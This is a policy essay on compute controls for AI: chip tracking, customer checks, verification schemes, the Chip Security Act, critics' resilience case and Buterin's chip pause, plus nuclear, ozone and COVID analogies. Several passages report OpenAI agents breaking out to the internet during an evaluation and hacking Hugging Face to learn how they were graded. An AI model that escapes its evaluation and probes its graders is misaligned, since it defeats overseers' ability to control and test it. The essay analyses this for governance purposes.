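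Location checks already exist on a modest scale. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines signal delay with readings from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, but gave no starting date. Because the software takes readings from the servers, it collects more than their location.

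### Customers, bills and workloads

The know-your-customer checks that Ansari describes cover the customer's name, who ultimately owns and runs its business, and what it wants the chips for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for identity checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Similar checks have since returned through export control. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on overseas data centres that rent computing to companies with headquarters in China. The data centres need a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. By the formula in American export rules, that is about 760 H100s. To comply, a data centre has to identify its large customers, but it can ignore somebody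 who rents eight chips. The attacker in case B would go undetected, which is unavoidable in a system that deliberately leaves small users alone.

Faisal also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia now demands customer lists from neoclouds before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has published no such requirement. If the report is right, a private company is collecting the names of neoclouds' customers, and no public rule governs what it may do with them.

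Cloud companies' bills already show how many chips each customer used and for how long. On chips like the H100, a training run of 10^26 operations would appear as about 69 million chip-hours. Ansari cites a proposal by Janet Egan and Heim that cloud companies keep a running total of each customer's use and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. The company would never open the customer's files. But a customer could divide the work among several companies so that no single bill showed the total. Regulators could detect this by pooling the companies' customer records, which would make the system considerably less private.

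Chip-hours don't show whether a customer is training a model, running a finished one or forecasting the weather. Software can often identify the type of job from patterns in power use, network traffic and memory access. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large jobs are training runs and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would correctly flag 95 training runs but also wrongly flag 495 other jobs. No one has systematically tested such classifiers against users who disguise their work.

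### Inspectors, power meters and satellites

An inspector can check whether a site still has its chips without counting all of them. If an owner has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500, each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being in place, so 60 checks would find nothing missing less than 5% of the time. If the owner had moved only 100, 60 checks would miss the removal more than half the time, and the inspector would need about 300 for the same confidence. American officials already visit some foreign buyers of controlled goods, so these inspections would require staff and a right of entry but no new methods.

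Inspectors can use power consumption to find sites that nobody declared. A run of 10^26 operations that draws 40 megawatts for 100 days is hard to hide from an electricity company, and satellites with infrared cameras can detect the waste heat. Smaller projects are much harder to detect. By Ansari's figures, training BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Many office buildings use more. Inspectors also cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation by power readings, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would raise a false alarm. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

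### Insiders

A secret training project needs engineers, builders and electricians, any of whom might talk. If 200 people know about the project and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87%. If fear or loyalty lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. Whistleblowing would therefore probably work much better against a company in a free country than against an army or a dictatorship. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but consider their effectiveness unclear for this reason.

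Financial rewards might persuade some people to report violations. The Foundation for American Innovation, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, supports the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that would give people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Baker and colleagues favour narrow programmes in which staff report to an authority rather than to the public. They also consider interviewing staff, and warn that any improved lie detector would be open to abuse.

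### Checking the work without seeing it

The most ambitious methods are meant to let an inspector verify what a data centre computed without the owner having to reveal it. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into confirming that the declared work is what the owner says it is and confirming that no undeclared work took place, in known data centres or hidden ones.

An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer keeps sealed records of the code, the data and the weights at regular intervals. The inspector picks a stretch at random, and a small cluster that both sides have secured runs it again. If the results match, that stretch was genuine. The cluster needs to output only whether they match, so the inspector never sees the model. Sensors also measure the site's power use, which shows whether the declared work accounts for everything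 the chips did.

Inspectors could also place network taps on the cables between chips to compare the traffic with the declared work. These taps could be added to existing data centres, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

The last approach is to build the monitoring into the chip. H100s already contain counters that record their operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. One alternative is to spread 10,000 circuit blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. The chip would stop when the allowance ran out, so it could enforce a limit as well as report on it.

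Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features on chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to evade all six. Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, they found a plausible solution to every problem they identified. But many of the devices don't exist yet, and the researchers expect that states could get round the technical layers until much more research is done.

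### What would be ready after an accident

The tools most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop counters on chips, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. That makes five and a half to eight years in total, so a system begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026 would be ready between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari also warns that chip-making may by then have spread to more countries, so that fewer chips would come from today's few producers.

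A policy window is much shorter than that. If an accident happened next year, governments could quickly demand customer lists, billing records and power readings, interview staff and set their intelligence agencies to work. The methods ready first would therefore mostly expose people and businesses. Methods designed to protect secrets, such as a sealed device that reveals only whether a company has kept the rules, would arrive years later. This is the best argument for preparing early, and it should appeal to people who fear surveillance as well as to those who fear AI. People who reject compute controls altogether can fairly object that governments would find it easier to switch on a system that had already been built.

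### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. Both have peaceful and dangerous uses, and the dangerous uses require large industrial plants. Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's lead authors, has separately proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

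Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the declarations. Its inspectors weigh and measure the material, watch it with cameras and seal containers. A seal shows that somebody has opened a container, though it does not stop a thief. Ansari recommends the same standard for chips, since no hardware can resist a determined state forever and an inspector mainly needs to notice the tampering.

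Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a country declares. It had signed the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq secretly worked on uranium enrichment there and at other sites. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights and a defector helped them. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment.

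The IAEA's board reaffirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a stronger, voluntary agreement. Countries that accept it must also declare related research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. They must admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice, sometimes less, and let them take samples from surfaces and soil, where traces of enrichment can linger for years. About 140 countries have brought it into force.

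For AI, Iraq's programme resembles case C. A register of declared data centres would miss a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. The episode is also somewhat reassuring about overreaction, because governments took six years to widen the inspections after a serious failure, and the new powers still concerned nuclear work rather than the general population. But nobody had died in a nuclear explosion as a result of that failure, and the pressure after a deadly AI accident could be much greater.

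In several ways the comparison with uranium fails.

- A weapon takes roughly 25 kg of highly enriched uranium by the IAEA's rule of thumb, and that amount has changed little. The computing needed for a given AI ability falls every year.
- Instruments can tell enriched uranium from natural uranium, because it contains a larger share of the isotope uranium-235. Training a dangerous model leaves no such trace in a chip, and no swab will reveal whether it did that or forecast the weather.
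- A stolen bomb is one bomb, but anybody who has a model's weights can copy them endlessly. An inspector who discovers a secret training run a month late may have nothing left to seize.
- The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept full inspections. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, the countries with the most to hide.

Chips are easier to oversee than uranium in two ways. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, whereas uranium ore occurs in many countries. Chips are also outdated within a few years, so a hidden stockpile becomes less useful, while uranium keeps for millions of years. On balance, the IAEA is a useful model for running inspections, but a poor guide to how much they would achieve.

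### Guardrails against abuse

Advocates of narrow oversight know that it could be used for other purposes. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, review the controls regularly, and develop monitoring that protects privacy. They would reserve compute controls for dangers that justify prevention, rather than those that courts can deal with afterwards. They also want every control to have substantive and procedural safeguards, which would ordinarily mean limits on what an authority may do and a way to challenge it.

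Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They say both sides should examine any device that a monitor attaches to a data centre. If a mechanism can also punish, for example by switching chips off, they say several parties should have to approve its use.

Physical safeguards will probably outlast rules. A new government could quickly rewrite a rule about who may read billing records, but it could not extract a company's code from a device that can report only a match or a mismatch. The exemption for small users looks the most fragile. As dangerous abilities need less computing, a government will have to either lower its threshold and watch more people, or keep the threshold and miss more of the danger. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of technical progress among the limits of their approach, and regular reviews cannot remove that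 limit.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to making one form of chip monitoring compulsory. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. He wanted rules on tracking and rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, is milder. It would require companies to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

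*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the draft excluded consumer hardware and did not allow features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postponed more invasive tools, such as remotely slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. These limits resemble the guardrails that Sastry and colleagues propose. The act is narrower than their programme in another way, because it deals with exported chips and where they end up. It would not apply to a data centre in Texas or reveal what any chip computes.

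A House committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, quotes its main provisions in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and could choose the kind, such as location signals or on-site audits. Rehman objects that the audits would be "periodic" rather than unannounced, giving owners time to move incriminating equipment.

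The chip industry has fought the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in 2025 the industry's trade associations asked for a full review of technical feasibility first. It also raises the worry that foreign buyers would abandon American chips they suspected of spying on them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia's own software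 now covers 100,000 chips, so the claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak, although nobody has shown that tracking would withstand determined smugglers.

In July 2026 supporters moved to put the act and two other measures against China into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Their chances improved in November because of a scandal unrelated to AI safety. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Congress was more likely to act after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). This fits Kingdon's account well, since the proposal had been waiting for a year and a half when the politics changed.

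On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three measures to the defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval they needed. At a hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

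## The case for resilience and open computing

Supporters of narrow oversight accept that it would miss the attacker in case B because they want to protect privacy. Opponents of compute controls conclude that governments are protecting the wrong thing. They would rather make the hospitals hard to break into and quick to recover, whoever attacks them. Many also want powerful AI to be widely available, so that defenders have it too. They disagree about why controls are wrong and whether any should exist.

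### Narayanan and Kapoor: limits that fail all at once

Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to change society about as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, as electricity and the internet did. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can get powerful AI, including export controls on chips, licences to build models and bans on open weights.

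Their practical objection is that such limits can't be maintained. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already public, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, estimates that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To preserve even that lead, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then paid access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan want advocates of controls to say in advance where they would stop.

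Supporters of open computing also think that limits make society brittle. If safety depends on keeping AI in a few hands, one leak of a model's weights or one cheaper training method can defeat the whole policy, and by then people may have neglected every other defence. A market with fewer models is also fragile because a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. Similarly, worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows.

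Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection is about legitimacy. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude, and forecasters have no similar past events or precise model to base them on. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that approves a halt at a 10% risk of extinction and rejects it at 0.1%, but a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk.

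Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every limit. They call chip export controls a modest measure, and they think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

The break-ins of 2026 exposed a gap in their original argument. They had written that organisations would not trust an AI system with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less critical work. Then, during an evaluation, before anyone had adopted the system for any work, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to find out how they were being graded.

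In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to this stage. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and more work on "AI control", meaning methods for keeping agents within set bounds. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They still do not propose limits on computing. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and called resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks.

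### Howard: power for those who are exempt

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the free teaching project fast.ai, worries less about whether controls would fail than about who would benefit from them. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models could concentrate power and roll back the social gains of the Enlightenment. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who demands such a guarantee in effect forbids public release. The companies that built the models still have full access, as do any government bodies that the rules exempt, and their advantage over everyone else grows as AI becomes more powerful.

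Howard would support open-source models instead, so that many people can study the dangers and work out how to counter them. He would regulate what people do with AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, according to a 2024 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in became public, Howard applied the argument to Anthropic. In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), he complained that the company was using its best model for frontier research while saying it would sabotage others who tried. He argued that a company that wants a slowdown should make sure it can't use its own best model. Howard does not want to slow AI research and would rather "open it up and democratize it". *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), a newsletter letter from the same month, describes businesses and governments hurrying to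 secure AI that nobody else can cut off, after both Anthropic and the US government restricted what others could do with frontier models.

Howard's objection is strongest against rules that exempt armies or let a few licensed companies carry on. A halt that applied to everyone would partly answer it, although the leading companies would keep the models they had already trained.

Some wealthy companies also support openness. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter of 24 July in favour of open-weight models, led by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories argue that closed models are not safe just because they are closed, since they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia gains when many organisations train and run models and none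 is strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi still thinks there are important arguments for openness, including that it makes power less concentrated.

### Thierer: permission as the exception

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, bases his case on the principle of limited government. His book *Permissionless Innovation* holds that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that anyone who wants to stop them must first show serious harm. He argues that if governments base policy on the worst case, the best cases never happen, and nobody can count the medicines or businesses that a licensing system prevented. Thierer prefers to rely on remedies that apply after harm, such as lawsuits and consumer protection law, and on the agencies that already regulate fields such as medicine and aviation.

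Thierer applied this to computing in 2023, when Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models and the data centres that run them. He warned of a coming battle over control of compute. He also criticised proposals for a worldwide AI authority, arguing that the surveillance and force it would need could themselves be dangerous. He later proposed a "learning period" during which Congress would hold back most new AI rules. The House of Representatives passed a related measure, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

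A deadly accident would weaken Thierer's position more than Howard's. Thierer's rule requires proof of serious harm, and the deaths of 300 patients would provide it. He could still object that limits on training do not address the harm that occurred, which would be a good answer in case B. In case A he would have to argue that lawsuits are enough to make AI companies careful, but they are not enough when the harm is too large for any company to compensate.

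### What resilience would mean for the hospitals

Resilience for the hospital network in the three invented cases means making a failure less likely and less deadly. Some measures work the same way no matter who is behind the model, while others depend on finding someone to hold responsible.

| Measure | Case A: known company | Case B: lone attacker | Case C: secret developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened network | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless the model finds flaws that defenders cannot |
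| Offline records and backups | Shorten the outage | Shorten the outage | Shorten the outage |
| Liability for the AI's side | Strong, because the company can pay | Weak, because nobody can find the attacker | Weak, above all if the developer is a state |
| Incident reporting | May reveal earlier escapes | Works only if users and rental firms also report | Depends on insiders |
| Defensive AI | Helps if the hospital can run it | Helps if the hospital can run it | May be outmatched |

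Hardening starts with ordinary work, such as installing security updates, requiring more than a password to log in, and dividing the network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest. If the 300 deaths were spread evenly over 20 hospitals, confining the failure to one hospital would reduce the deaths to 15. Backups reduce the harm after an attack succeeds. Suppose the outage lasts five days and 60 patients die each day. Restoring the systems after three days would save 120 people, and giving doctors an offline copy of records and drug orders within 12 hours might save as many as 270.

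Liability gives somebody a financial reason to do this work in advance. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would start by making the users of AI liable, since they decide what to do with it. He would add the companies that build it or offer it as a service, because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and does catastrophic harm with it. That would push every owner to improve security, but in the invented cases the hospitals might have to pay even though they are victims themselves. Liability also hinders innovation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that American law limited it for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media.

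Incident reports let one organisation learn from another's failure. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other AI companies looked for similar incidents and found some they had missed. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of frontier models to report incidents, and defines those models partly by the computing used to train them. Matias and Zhang object that a computing threshold overlooks AI agents, whose danger depends more on how independently they act and which tools they can use. Developers of open-weight models often cannot see how people use them, so Matias and Zhang want reports from all the companies between the developer and the user.

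The Hugging Face break-in is also some evidence for wide access to defensive AI. By OpenAI's own account, quoted by TechCentral.ie, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion with its own open-source models when OpenAI got in touch. Closed models might have done as well, but the company didn't need anybody's permission to use the open ones. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access. But Hugging Face employs AI specialists, while a rural hospital may not have even one full-time security expert. This is why Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted attack tests for hospitals, schools and power grids. They think Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of an Anthropic model skilled at hacking, is important but insufficient.

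### Who pays

Resilience is expensive. In January 2025 the US health department proposed stricter security rules for hospitals, clinics, insurers and their suppliers, including a duty to be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours. It estimated that the rules would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in total. American agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so preventing one of the invented accidents would be worth about $4 billion. To justify their cost on that benefit alone, the rules would have to prevent eight or nine such accidents in five years. But they would also protect against ordinary ransomware, which hits hospitals every year.

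The hospitals would pay most of this cost and pass it on to patients, insurers and taxpayers. In 2024 the Biden administration asked Congress for $800 million to help about 2,000 hospitals with the greatest need, or about $400,000 each. Making AI companies liable would move some of the cost to them, but only if somebody can prove which company was at fault.

Governments neglect resilience partly because it is harder to carry out than restrictions on AI companies. A president can restrict the companies by decree, and they bear the cost. Hardening thousands of hospitals takes legislation, public money and cooperation between agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not known for its competence at this, but they argue that it has to learn because limits on AI will eventually fail. Still, a fair comparison would consider how governments would actually run compute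 controls and fund resilience.

### Buterin's emergency pause

Buterin agrees with much of this but would keep an emergency brake. His programme, "d/acc", aims to speed up technologies that defend people without giving more power to a central authority. He proposes cleaner indoor air, faster detection of new viruses, software mathematically proved free of certain flaws, and personal AI that warns its owner of manipulation. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he answers people who think Bostrom's hypothesis requires a single world power that watches everybody. He would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down every attacker.

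Buterin would try liability first. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years, to give these defences more time if they needed it.

In the scheme Buterin describes, every industrial AI chip would contain a small trusted component that let the chip run for only a week at a time. Running it longer would require new digital signatures from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not let one company or army keep using its chips while stopping the rest. Buterin considers this the main advantage over a legal order to shut down, from which governments would probably exempt their armed forces. He regards militaries as the most likely source of an AI disaster.

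Consumer devices would not need such a component. Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

Buterin would use the pause if there were warning signs that nearly superintelligent AI was starting to act in ways that risked catastrophic damage. A hospital failure that killed 300 people would not automatically qualify. Case C might, if investigators found that the secret model was far ahead of all others, while case B would probably call for better defences. Buterin describes both liability and the pause as temporary measures with gaps. He expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

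The design has drawbacks because it is simple. It cannot exempt defenders, so a hospital that relied on AI in a data centre to detect intruders would lose it along with everybody else. Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI chips by refusing to sign, which would make each of them a target for bribery and threats. The system would also need a grace period for accidental delays, because even if each body signed on time in 99.9% of weeks, the chance of at least one missed signature in a year would be about 14%. Chips already in use lack the component, so the brake would not work fully until owners had replaced them.

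### Whether defence would come in time

The strongest objection to resilience is that an attack can spread in hours, while repairs take weeks or years. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. Microsoft had issued a security update against it two months earlier, but the infected trusts either hadn't installed it or were running versions of Windows too old for it. An AI model that can find new flaws speeds up the attacker's work but doesn't help a hospital install updates faster. Matias and Zhang also cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available AI models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices.

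When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, critics of open-weight models argued that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready by the time an open-weight equivalent appeared. Lambert replied in *Interconnects* that the critics were turning many unknowns into one broad policy, and that this could leave defenders even less prepared.

Buterin answers that defenders will have better AI too. He concedes that a bug-finder available only to attackers would do great harm in the short term, but argues that if everyone has one, developers can find flaws before they release a program. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of automated testing programs, which have outperformed humans at finding certain flaws for years. These programs were free to all and became standard tools of defence. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank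 CNAS, is more cautious and concludes that the advantage will vary from tool to tool, with neither side bound to gain it. Once a flaw is found and fixed, users must still install the fix. An update was already available to WannaCry's victims, and AI would have helped them only if it had tested and installed it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reply that controls would delay dangerous abilities by only a few months, so defenders have to prepare anyway. But a few months is longer than the two months English hospitals had to fix their systems before WannaCry. A short delay could therefore be valuable, though its value would depend almost entirely on whether hospitals used it to repair their systems.

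Defence against engineered diseases looks harder, because it involves buildings and bodies as well as software. Buterin estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, fast warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, roughly enough to stop measles, since one case infects 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. Measles would still spread after a tenfold cut, the low end of his overall range. Buterin admits that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, and he relies on AI to help introduce them faster. He adds that even partial defences might deter a powerful AI that could not be sure of winning. They would do less to deter a cult that wanted to kill as many people as possible and didn't mind failing.

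Late defences would also weaken political support for open models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single major misuse could quickly turn the public against them. If case B happened before the hospitals had hardened their networks, voters would hear that a freely downloadable model had killed 300 people, and supporters of openness would have to explain why the right response was better hospital software.

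## Would a deadly accident bring demands for control? Past disasters

If an accident with a free AI model killed 300 people, voters might demand strict controls, or they might lose interest within a month. People worried about AI debated which was more likely before ChatGPT existed, mostly by comparing AI with nuclear power and pandemics. These comparisons are relevant to the first three steps towards a security state: whether people would blame AI, whether they would demand control, and whether governments would respond by controlling computing.

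### The dispute of 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky shared a tweet by the writer David Chapman, who doubted that an AI disaster would rally the public. The argument was that governments had lost interest in pandemics even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lc (2022) replied that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island was a better comparison.

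That accident did not conclusively kill anyone, yet according to the pseudonymous lc it led to rules that made new American reactors too expensive to build. In lc's view, the public responds differently to a pandemic because it is a natural event, while a reactor accident leaves an industry to punish. If journalists could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company, lc expected AI research to nearly stop and the security state to grow. The longer-term response would resemble the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with "a TSA and a war in the wrong country" (the TSA runs American airport security) and bigger budgets and powers for the intelligence agencies.

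Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, called the post's title too confident. He thought an accident could delay dangerous AI or speed it up. He did not expect an accident to make a civilisation competent at alignment unless that civilisation was nearly competent already. The most useful accident he could imagine would come 20 to 40 years before human-level AI and might slow the field by five years. He did not expect to see an accident like that.

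Other readers described how an accident could make matters worse. In the comments on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, ryan_b warned that Congress would write rules by its own criteria and might outlaw promising safety work by mistake. Researchers might also stop asking whether their work was right once they had a law to comply with. Jackson Wagner expected a crackdown to end the most advanced projects, after which others would start abroad or in secret. This would delay the first very powerful system but make it less likely to be safe. The user burmesetheater imagined a government that banned the public from buying AI chips while the laboratories carried on.

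The post mentions an accident that kills 10 million people. Another commenter, Bucky, agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong rules, but thought small ones were more likely to happen and less likely to change anything. The three invented accidents, with 300 deaths each, are small by that standard.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a valve stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident.

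A presidential commission criticised the operators' training, the control room and the federal regulator. The regulator then tightened its rules on training, plant design and emergency planning, and the nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Foreign governments studied the accident but signed no treaty, because it had done no harm abroad and the United States could correct the faults itself.

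The accident probably did less to stop reactor construction in the United States than lc suggests. The regulator issued no permits to build new reactors between 1978 and 2012, but utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because electricity demand was growing slowly and borrowing was expensive. They also finished many reactors they had already begun, so the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

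An accident would have to stop the AI industry while it is booming. If new rules worked like those for nuclear reactors, they would mostly keep out newcomers, and companies that already had large data centres would go on using them.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 killed two workers within hours, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness in the following months. UN bodies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. Soviet officials told the world nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Sweden demanded an explanation.

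On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires countries to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can request and give help. The agency could move quickly because the Soviet Union was already a member and because drafts already existed. In the years after Three Mile Island, and partly in response to it, the agency's experts had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, which governments turned into the binding conventions.

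Neither convention limited what a country could build or gave inspectors access to its plants. A treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports. If governments responded to an AI accident in the same way, they would first promise to warn each other about escaped models. A cap on training would meet much more resistance, and no AI body yet has the atomic agency's membership or expertise.

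The Fukushima accident of March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the international response was only a voluntary action plan. The strongest reaction outside Japan came from Germany, some 9,000 km away, which decided within four months to close all its nuclear plants. Germany had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and relaxed it only in 2010, so its politicians already had a policy they could return to.

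### The ozone layer

No deadly accident led to the treaty that saved the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought limits for about a decade. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention without limits on CFCs, and two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

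The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning. It required countries to halve their use of CFCs within about twelve years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members have since tightened it repeatedly and phased out about 98% of the substances it covers.

The ozone hole made the problem urgent, but most of the groundwork came before it. The UN Environment Programme had been bringing governments together for years. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986 because it expected to sell substitutes. Governments did not need complete proof to agree on limits, since scientists firmly linked the hole to CFCs only around the time the Montreal Protocol was signed.

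AI companies have no harmless substitute ready to sell in place of frontier models, but they might still support controls that smaller rivals could not afford to comply with. Their support would make a treaty or licensing law easier to pass, but such controls would also concentrate power in the way Howard fears.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million more deaths than normal. In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty on pandemics, and they adopted one in May 2025. It has no means of enforcement, and the United States did not take part. Members also postponed one of the hardest questions, the terms for sharing samples of new germs and the vaccines developed from them.

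Chapman's example is a serious one, but even there, mass death led to demands for control. Within weeks of the first outbreaks, governments closed borders and ordered billions of people to stay at home. Later they lost interest in preventing the next pandemic. The equivalent for AI would be harsh emergency measures against the public, followed by little lasting oversight of the laboratories.

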